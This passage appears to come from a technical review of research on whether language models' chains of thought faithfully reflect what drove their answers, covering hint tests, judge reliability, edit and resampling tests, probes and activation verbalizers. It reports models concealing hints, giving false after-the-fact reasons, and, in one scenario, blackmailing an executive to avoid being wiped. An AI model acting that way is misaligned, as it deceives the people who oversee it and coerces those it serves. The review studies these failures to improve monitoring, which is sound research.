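A second language model, called the judge, usually decides whether an explanation mentions the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told their judge to pass an explanation only if it presented the hint as a reason for the change of answer, not if it merely repeated the hint. In one of their examples, a model must choose which culture built temple mounds, and the prompt includes a Stanford professor's preference for the wrong option, Hohokam. One explanation passes because the model writes that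 Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. Another fails because it only asserts that the Hohokam built the mounds.

### Correcting for chance

Some answers would have switched even without the hint, because models are sensitive to small changes in wording and their output can vary between runs. Suppose the clinic runs the test on 1,000 patients for whom the model first chose B. With the hint, 200 answers switch to A, and the explanations for 90 of them mention the doctor's preference. The uncorrected mention rate is 90/200, or 45%.

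The clinic then repeats the test with a neutral sentence in place of the hint, and 20 answers switch to A. About 20 of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, which leaves about 180 that the hint caused. If none of the explanations for those 20 switches mentioned the hint, the corrected rate is 90/180, or 50%. If all 20 did, the rate is 70/180, or 39%. The neutral run doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because its prompts contain no hint to mention.

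In Chua and Evans's experiments, hints typically switched 10–30% of the reasoning models' answers, but about 1–5% of answers switched for reasons unrelated to the hint. If the rates were 10% and 5%, up to half the switches could be accidental. The true share would be smaller on questions with four options, since an accidental switch counts only if it lands on the hinted option.

### From the first tests to reasoning models

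Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when the pattern led them to a wrong answer, the models still argued for that answer in detail.

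*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models using six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer, an answer key hidden in the prompt's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained without authorization. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

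Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. When the hint was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 7%. This well-known comparison covers only one hint, and the reasoning models mentioned other hints much less often.

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
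|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the correct answer in each example | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were built from the same base model, so later training must account for most of the gap between them. Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models learn to leave hints out because developers reward explanations that look good. To test this, they collected pairs of explanations that reached the same answer to the same question, one that mentioned the hint and one that didn't. They asked GPT-4o to rate how well each followed the user's instructions. When the scores weren't tied, the explanation that left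 out the hint scored higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model that wrote them. This evidence is indirect, because Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers used.

### Results from 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues, and got 10,276 switches that a judge could assess. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall mention rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Newer models had higher mention rates than older ones from the same developer in both of Young's comparisons. The study didn't include the leading closed models.

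These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 switches in three ways. A keyword search gave a mention rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to assess the explanations that contained no keywords raised it to 82.6%, while Sonnet alone gave 69.7%. The choice of judge also changes which hints models seem least likely to mention.

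| Hint | Switches | Sonnet | Keywords plus panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from Sonnet's scores that models are least likely to mention social pressure, such as an expert's opinion. By the other method, models mention the professor's opinion more often than any other hint, probably because the keyword search accepts any reference to a professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Young also says the ranking of models is stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh under Sonnet to first under the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think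 falls from third to ninth. He didn't check either method against human labels, so it's unclear which is more accurate.

Differences in method also make it hard to compare studies, so DeepSeek-R1's scores can't be read as a trend. It scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in Chua and Evans's test using the professor's opinion, and 74.8% in Young's study. Young attributes the gap between his figure and Chen's to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model.

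Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter can't include reasons. Whatever the cause, a clinic that sees only final answers would miss most mentions of the hint.

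### The dispute over sequential text

Barez and colleagues (2025) trace unfaithful explanations partly to the transformer architecture, in which many components work at the same time. A model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may simultaneously recall the answer as a memorized fact, find it in the multiplication table for 8, and calculate it. Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning, as a single sequence of steps, can capture at most one of these routes, and that models tend to write one concise, plausible account even when other routes affected the answer.

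They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how those factors combined. It doesn't have to record every calculation. They acknowledge that much of the evidence about parallel routes comes from small models.

They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model computed. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

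The argument is a good reason not to assume that an explanation matches the computation, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation fails to. It also can't explain the results of hint tests. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture, yet one mentioned the professor about eight times as often as the other. A sequence of words can easily name two influences, as in "The kidneys favor B, but the senior doctor prefers A." The argument is stronger when applied to descriptions of how the network combined those influences, which would be much harder to give.

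In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They argue that any short account of a distributed computation has to leave things out, so an explanation can omit the hint and still reflect part of what the model did.

### The reply's experiments

Zaman and Srivastava first ran hint tests on three small models. When a model switched its answer, the explanation omitted the hint in roughly 80% of cases or more. They then applied other tests to those explanations. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and about 60% in the highest setting. In another, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and counted the explanation as faithful if forgetting any single step changed the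 answer the model gave without written reasoning. For one model, at least half of the explanations they could test this way passed.

Both tests measure whether the reasoning matters to the answer, but not whether it names what influenced the answer. An explanation can pass either test without revealing the senior doctor's role to the clinic.

Next, they sampled 128 explanations per question and kept those that reached the hinted answer. If *n* explanations remain and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen explanations mentions it is

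$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

This figure rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16 for the professor's opinion in one of the small models and stayed below 50% in the other two. It hardly rose for the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many omissions reflect incompleteness. They argue that if models mentioned hints only at random, the curves for different hints would grow similarly.

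That doesn't follow, because the curves depend strongly on how often a single explanation mentions the hint. At a rate of 10%, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. At 0.2%, it is 3%. Random mentions at different rates would therefore produce a steep curve for one hint and a flat one for another. The clinic also reads only one explanation per patient, so it would miss a mention that appeared only in the other 15.

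The experiment also doesn't confirm the paper's suggestion that tight length limits cause the omissions, because drawing more explanations doesn't make any of them longer. Other evidence on length is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that explanations omitting the hint tended to be longer than those mentioning it. In Chua and Evans's pairs, the explanation that omitted it was usually shorter. Chua and Evans also told ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, and mention rates didn't rise significantly. If the models had omitted the hint only to save space, that instruction should have raised the rates.

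The reply's most informative experiment measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Suppose the model in the clinic gives A a 10% probability when it has the original prompt and the reasoning it wrote for that prompt. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability from 10% to 35%, a direct effect of 25 points. Keeping the original prompt but substituting the reasoning written under the hint raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a reliable indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

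So the reasoning often influenced the answer, but a rationalization could do that too. The doctor's preference might lead the model to write "A is gentler on the kidneys", and that sentence might then push it toward A. The clinic would read a sentence that affected the answer but not learn why the model wrote it.

The judge in these experiments was also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava labeled 100 explanations by hand and found that its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. By these figures, it flagged 14 explanations, only 5 of which credited the hint, and missed 11 others that did. The errors roughly cancel, so the overall rate is about right, but many individual labels are wrong. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated the ellipsis and forgetting tests on explanations containing none of the hint's key words, and the results were similar.

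Part of the disagreement is about the word "faithful". Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Their argument about compression works well for minor influences, but a hint that reverses the answer is not minor, and mentioning it takes only a few words. Barez and colleagues define an explanation as unfaithful if it leaves out a causally important factor, so one that omits such a hint is unfaithful. They respond to the reply in a single sentence, saying that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. This is a fair warning to the clinic, but it doesn't answer the objection about what hint tests measure.

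### Omission and false statement

Suppose the senior doctor's preference changed the model's answer from B to A. None of the explanations below mentions that preference, so they would all get the same score on a hint test, but they would mislead the clinic in different ways.

| Explanation | Problem |
|---|---|
| "A works faster than B." (true) | Leaves out the preference |
| "The kidneys do not clear A." | Leaves out the preference and is false about the medicine |
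| "Nobody's opinion affected this choice." | Is false about how the model chose |

The first explanation contains no error, but a reader could mistake it for the whole reason. The clinic can check the second against its own prompt, which says that the kidneys do clear A. It needs the result of the hint test to catch the problem with the third.

Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling an explanation "lossy, not false" when it leaves out a shortcut the model took, but "actively misleading" when it gives reasons for an answer that a hint produced. The Hohokam explanation, for example, deserves the second label because it supported the hinted answer with a false claim about history. Zaman and Srivastava give examples in which explanations that omit the hint contain factual errors or strained readings, such as treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear.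 These examples don't show how common such errors are.

A chain of thought is rarely presented as a complete list of what affected the answer, so leaving out an influence is harder to excuse in reply to a direct question about the cause. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave him out. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

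| Model | Disclosed an extreme reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most replies gave another reason, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. When the inserted sentence caused the omission, such a reply describes the model's process falsely, not just incompletely.

The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues include every run with an inserted sentence, even those where the expected item stayed in the list. When the reason was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 kept that item in 44% of its lists. If all its disclosures came from the other 56%, its rate for those lists would be 63% instead of 35.3%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to 7%.

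Hao and colleagues describe the false replies as concealment, which would require the model to have access to the inserted sentence when it answered the follow-up question. A model without that access would have been confabulating. One published reply describes the sentence, so a model had access to it at least once. Hao and colleagues also found that directions linked to deception were strongly active during the false replies, but activity alone doesn't show that those directions produced the replies.

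Models may disclose different influences in the reasoning they write while working than in explanations they give afterwards. In Young's tests, under either scoring method, models mentioned the unauthorized answer key in most of the reasoning it had influenced. When Hao and colleagues asked for reasons afterwards, models disclosed the extreme ones least. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish that the type of explanation caused this difference, but a clinic shouldn't assume that a model that discloses its reasons while it works will disclose them as readily when a nurse asks later.

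### What a mention does not prove

A model might mention the senior doctor in every explanation, whether or not the doctor's preference affected the answer. To detect this, researchers also have to check the explanations for answers that didn't switch. In the clinic's test, 800 answers stayed at B. If the judge finds that 40 of their explanations credit the doctor's preference, as do 90 of the explanations for switched answers, then only 90 of the 130 mentions, or 69%, come from switched answers. Chua and Evans ran this kind of check and found that reasoning models did better than they would have by mentioning hints at random, except when the hint was the inserted earlier answer or "Are you sure?"

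A high mention rate is also weak evidence that a model would mention influences nobody planted. The hint is a conspicuous sentence in the prompt, which a model can easily repeat. A habit of choosing whichever medicine the prompt names last isn't stated in the prompt, so a model that always mentions the doctor might never mention that habit. Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests may encourage developers to train models to mention test hints, which could raise scores without making explanations more accurate about anything else.

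An accurate mention is evidence only about the influence it names. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate of mentions doesn't guarantee that the other steps in an explanation had any effect. An explanation could correctly credit the senior doctor in its first sentence, then give ten sentences of pharmacology that played no part in the answer.

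## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

When a model explains why it chose medicine B, it may have settled on B while processing the prompt, then written the explanation to fit. Or it may have worked out the choice as it wrote, and would have chosen differently without the text. The explanation would read the same in both cases, so researchers change the text to see whether the answer changes, or check whether the answer is already present in the activations before the model writes the text.

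### Truncating and corrupting the text

Tamera Lanham and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2023 with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A truncation test cuts off the chain of thought after, say, its third sentence and makes the model answer at once. A corruption test inserts a mistake, such as "the kidneys do not clear medicine A", and checks whether the model follows it. The ellipsis test that Zaman and Srivastava used is more drastic because it removes the whole chain. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the text to reach it.

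Lanham and colleagues tested one family of proprietary models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Marasovic, Stringham and Bentham, 2024) reports that they found dependence on the written reasoning rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then fell. A likely reason for the fall is that larger models can answer more questions directly. These tests therefore don't distinguish between a model that doesn't use its text and one that could answer without it, and a low dependence score on easy questions is a poor guide to what the model does on hard ones.

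In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out a further problem with corrupting the written reasoning. A model that knows the right answer has to choose between giving it and following the planted mistake. Developers would usually prefer the right answer, but the test counts giving it as evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

### Scoring one step at a time

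In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' chains had minimal effect on their answers to math problems, and that removing half the steps barely hurt performance. The figures come from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), in which Zhao, Sun and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. When they removed the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly.

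To score a step, Zhao and colleagues slightly changed the numbers in it, stopped the chain there and made the model answer. They measured how much this changed the model's confidence in the answer it had given after the full chain. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}|+|\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

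Suppose the clinic's model is calculating a dose. With the earlier steps intact, altering one step lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 97% to 96%. With the earlier steps altered, the same change lowers it from 45% to 15%. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.30)/2, or 0.155. A test that only kept the earlier steps intact would have missed most of this effect, because those steps already contained enough to determine the answer.

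Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this definition, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B.

These percentages probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. Because the model has to answer immediately after each tested step, a calculation whose result matters only three steps later can score close to zero. Intermediate calculations did make up most of the low-scoring steps, and later steps tended to score higher. Deleting the low-scoring steps from a finished chain doesn't show whether they were needed, since the remaining steps may already include their results.

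A retraining experiment avoids that objection. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened chains. The retrained model then had to write the later steps without the ones they had cut. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average chain shrank from 732 tokens to 488. They call this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained. About a third of the model's original reasoning text was therefore unnecessary, at least after retraining.

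### Sampling many continuations

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single edited transcript is weak evidence of what a sentence does, because a reasoning model samples its text and one prompt can lead to many different chains of reasoning. If the clinic deletes a sentence and the answer changes from B to A, the model might have given A on that run anyway. If the answer stays at B, the model may have restated the deleted point later.

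They keep the chain up to a given sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. They then compare the answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a sentence of different meaning in the same place. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities:

$$\text{importance}(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid\text{without }s)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid\text{without }s)}{p(a\mid\text{with }s)}$$

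Suppose 90% of continuations choose B after the sentence "Medicine A would build up", and 60% choose B when the model writes something else there. The importance is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx 0.31\text{ nats}$$

With 100 continuations, a measured rate of 60% has a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so even this method can't reliably detect a small effect of one sentence.

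A stricter version of the test deals with repetition by counting only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appears later. Macar and colleagues resample each time the content returns, and they define the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed to keep it out.

They applied this to a scenario in which a model reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences that put the model's own survival first had little effect on the blackmail, though they would seem to explain it. These sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. A value of 0.003 would move a 50% probability by about 4 points. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The simpler measure had shown little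 difference between kinds of sentence. Macar and colleagues present the self-preservation finding as a null result about the text, and they leave open whether the models' activations represent self-preservation in a way the text doesn't show.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depends heavily on who writes it. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail hardly changed how often it occurred. When the researchers instead sampled replacements from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning, blackmail fell by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence. Handwritten text often looked out of place, and the model ignored or overrode it. The immediate effects differed less than the final ones. The next stretch of text changed the plan in 64.7% of blackmail cases after a handwritten sentence and 67.4% after a sampled one. A sampled sentence expressing doubt may also contain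 something extra, such as an alternative plan, which could explain part of its advantage.

Resampling can also trace an influence that isn't mentioned in the text. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied progressively longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Any chain that argues for an answer should have this effect to some degree, so the rise alone doesn't isolate the hint's influence. Comparing hinted and unhinted chains gives better evidence of that influence. The word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often in the hinted chains. The researchers call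 this nudged reasoning, in which a hint biases many small decisions about what to recall and whether to reconsider.

A similar pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B judged job applications. Its chains of thought almost never mentioned a candidate's ethnicity or gender, but differences in what the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the effect of those attributes on its decisions, averaged over eight resumes. This figure comes from a regression, not resampling, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight resumes. A reader could not detect this effect from one chain, and the method requires hundreds of runs, which makes it impractical for monitoring a model as it works.

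### Answers decoded before the reasoning

If a model chooses its answer before writing its reasoning, a probe should be able to find that answer in its activations. Cox and colleagues tested this on five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers used linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the answer the model would give after its reasoning.

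The table shows AUC scores averaged across the five models. An AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Accuracy gained by writing | Probe AUC before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging social behavior | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
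| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often worked out the logic answers while writing, but had usually settled their answers to the other tasks beforehand. However, how much writing helped was less closely related to how hard the answers were to decode than this conclusion suggests. Writing helped about as much on sport as on logic, though the sport answers were much easier to decode. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained more from writing than any other model (24.2 points), yet its answers were also the easiest to decode (AUC 0.878).

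Next, the researchers steered the models along the probe's direction while the models were writing. This flipped answers more often than equally strong steering in a random perpendicular direction. In some of the steered chains, the models made up facts to support the new answer, including a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, they stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. But Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may have acted on the answer directly, because it continued through the answer's tokens. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

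In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At points throughout each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. A probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far, a prompt cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, and a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked whether the text had indicated an answer yet. They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer can predict the final answer before the text reveals it.

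On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, this happened often. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports that the best probe's accuracy was 88% averaged over all positions, compared with 25% for guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. The table shows the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did.

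| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap almost vanished on harder questions for DeepSeek-R1 but only halved for GPT-OSS. The gap also depends on the monitor, which was instructed to give no answer until the text justified one. A model that leaned toward B while seriously checking A would therefore count as performative. Goodfire says it doesn't use "performative" to suggest deception.

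### Why an early answer does not make later text idle

Suppose a probe on the clinic's model predicts B before the model writes anything, and the model does answer B. Reasoning that pointed to a different answer might still have changed that answer. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, probes predicted the final answer on anachronisms almost perfectly for every model. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers, so the models mostly did not need the written reasoning. But a misleading chain of reasoning reversed more than half the answers in every model.

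Even when early predictions are usually right, the remaining text may help when they are wrong. Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux this saved 67.7% of the tokens, with a net loss of 3.3% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it saved 33.4% with no loss. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively.) Most of the later text was unnecessary for most questions, but a clinic using the model would want to know which patients' cases needed it.

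When models reason in vectors instead of words, researchers can test separately when an answer becomes available and which steps the final answer still depends on. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* with models that take six such steps. They stopped a model after each step to see whether it could already answer correctly, and in separate runs replaced one step with zeros and let the model continue. On CommonsenseQA, the first few steps were enough for most of the questions the models could solve. Zeroing a single step still changed some answers, usually fewer than 10%. On GSM8K arithmetic, where the models kept solving more problems as they took more steps, zeroing a step changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models. As in other tests that use zeros, the effect on answers may be exaggerated.

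### Tasks that need the writing

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, so a weaker model may need written reasoning for a question that a stronger one can answer without it. When Boppana and colleagues gave the same MMLU-Redux questions to models of different sizes in the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could decode the largest model's answers almost from the start. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

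This makes it risky to apply old results to new models. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine agreed that findings from smaller open models may not hold for the newest commercial systems. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposes treating the chain as a scratchpad for tasks difficult enough to demand a lot of memory or planning, not as a full account of how the model reasoned. METR asked whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggested that it might. The argument by Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning has to pass through written tokens also supports this view.

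By this standard, monitoring is poorly suited to a choice between two medicines and better suited to a schedule for twelve interacting drugs. But a model needs to write out only the hard parts of a task, so it could still leave out a simple influence such as the senior doctor's preference.

### Text that helps without its meaning

A chain of thought might contribute to the answer even if its words don't mean what they appear to mean. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper at ICML 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that people should stop reading the text as a record of thought. In their main experiment, they trained transformers to solve mazes using examples that included the steps a standard search algorithm took to find the path. They trained other models on examples whose steps belonged to a different maze.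 Accuracy was high when all the steps were correct and when all of them were swapped, and it dipped only when the training data mixed the two. The models seemed to benefit more from a consistent pattern than from correct content.

Quanta Magazine describes a similar result from 2024, when New York University researchers found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues also report a study in which seeing a model's intermediate text, or a summary of it, made people trust the model's answers more, whether or not the answers were right.

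The maze results show that text can help models trained that way even when it lacks its usual meaning, but they are weaker evidence about a model that learned from human writing and reasons in English. In such models, Zhao and colleagues changed only numbers, and Macar and colleagues changed what sentences meant. Both found that some steps had large effects on the answer, which would not happen if the text were meaningless padding. The position paper is also narrower than its title suggests. It objects to users treating the text as a window into the model, and it explicitly exempts research into how the tokens help the model.

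Reasoning models sometimes write "aha", which DeepSeek's researchers presented as a moment of insight. Boppana and colleagues reply in part that such turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts substantially. Goodfire's own figures show a weaker link. Responses with consistently high confidence contained half as many turning points as the others, and individual turning points did not reliably coincide with a shift. An "aha" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but poor evidence that anything changed at that word.

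### When the test changes the mechanism

An edit can also change the process it is meant to reveal. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B sums of two three-digit numbers, with the working written out in a fixed format. For 312 + 245, the working would be 312 + 200 = 512, 512 + 40 = 552, 552 + 5 = 557. If a researcher changes the second 512 to 612, a model that uses the written number should continue with 652, and one that ignores it should continue with 552.

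Across five places in the working, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the altered sum about half the time and the original sum otherwise. Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after an edit and labeled 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3% of these, the model explicitly corrected the error. In 13.3%, it used the wrong number in its reasoning but still gave the right sum, and in 10.0% it added an unnecessary step that made the error look intentional. It carried the error through to a wrong sum in only 3.3%.

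Kang and colleagues suspected that the model uses its written steps in normal runs and ignores them only when they contain an error, whereas the usual reading is that it mostly ignores them. They tested this on the second addition, where the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time. They recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other sums with no errors, then forced it to use those patterns while processing the altered working. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. When they imposed patterns recorded from altered sums instead, the figure was 14.7%, so imposing attention patterns did not by itself cause the increase.

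When the researchers altered activations instead of text, the model mostly followed changes made between layers 5 and 19, and mostly gave the original result when the changes were made earlier or later. They infer that the early layers detect an inconsistency and later layers route attention around it.

The 73.3% figure does not estimate how often the model uses the step in normal runs, because the borrowed attention patterns are also artificial. The experiment also covers only one easy task, although Kang and colleagues suspect that the same problem can arise on hard tasks, whose individual steps are often easy. The result still weakens the inference that a step is unused if editing it leaves the answer unchanged. If the clinic changes "Medicine A would build up" to "Medicine A would clear quickly" and the model still chooses B, the model may have originally based B on the unedited sentence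 and returned to the prompt only because the new sentence contradicted the prompt.

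## Translating activations into text and checking the translation

Kang and colleagues' result gives researchers a reason to study a run without editing it. A probe allows this, but only for a property someone has thought to train it on. The J-lens returns single tokens without showing how they relate. An activation verbalizer uses a second language model to describe an activation in sentences. For one of the activations behind the choice of medicine B, it might produce "Medical question; patient's kidneys are weak; about to name the safer drug". Anyone can read this description, but it may reflect the second model's guesses more than the activation.

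### Two ways to train a verbalizer

Nobody can look up the correct description of an activation to use as a training example, so an activation oracle learns from questions about text instead. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran texts through a target model, saved the activations, and trained a copy of the model to use them to answer questions about the texts, for which the correct answers were already known. The questions covered instructions the model had received, whether a review was positive, and which words came just before or after the saved positions. The training set contained about a million examples.

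To use the oracle, a researcher writes a question with placeholder tokens in front. At each placeholder, the software scales a saved activation *v* to the length of the oracle's own activation *h* and adds it:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. The software stretches a saved activation of (0, 2) to the same length, giving (0, 5), and adds it to *h* to get (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the saved activation but not its original length.

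Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that examined the model's internals. They also tested two other kinds of secret, and a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target model to work as a pair. The verbalizer gets a single activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training aims to make the reconstruction loss as small as possible:

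$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt vector. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

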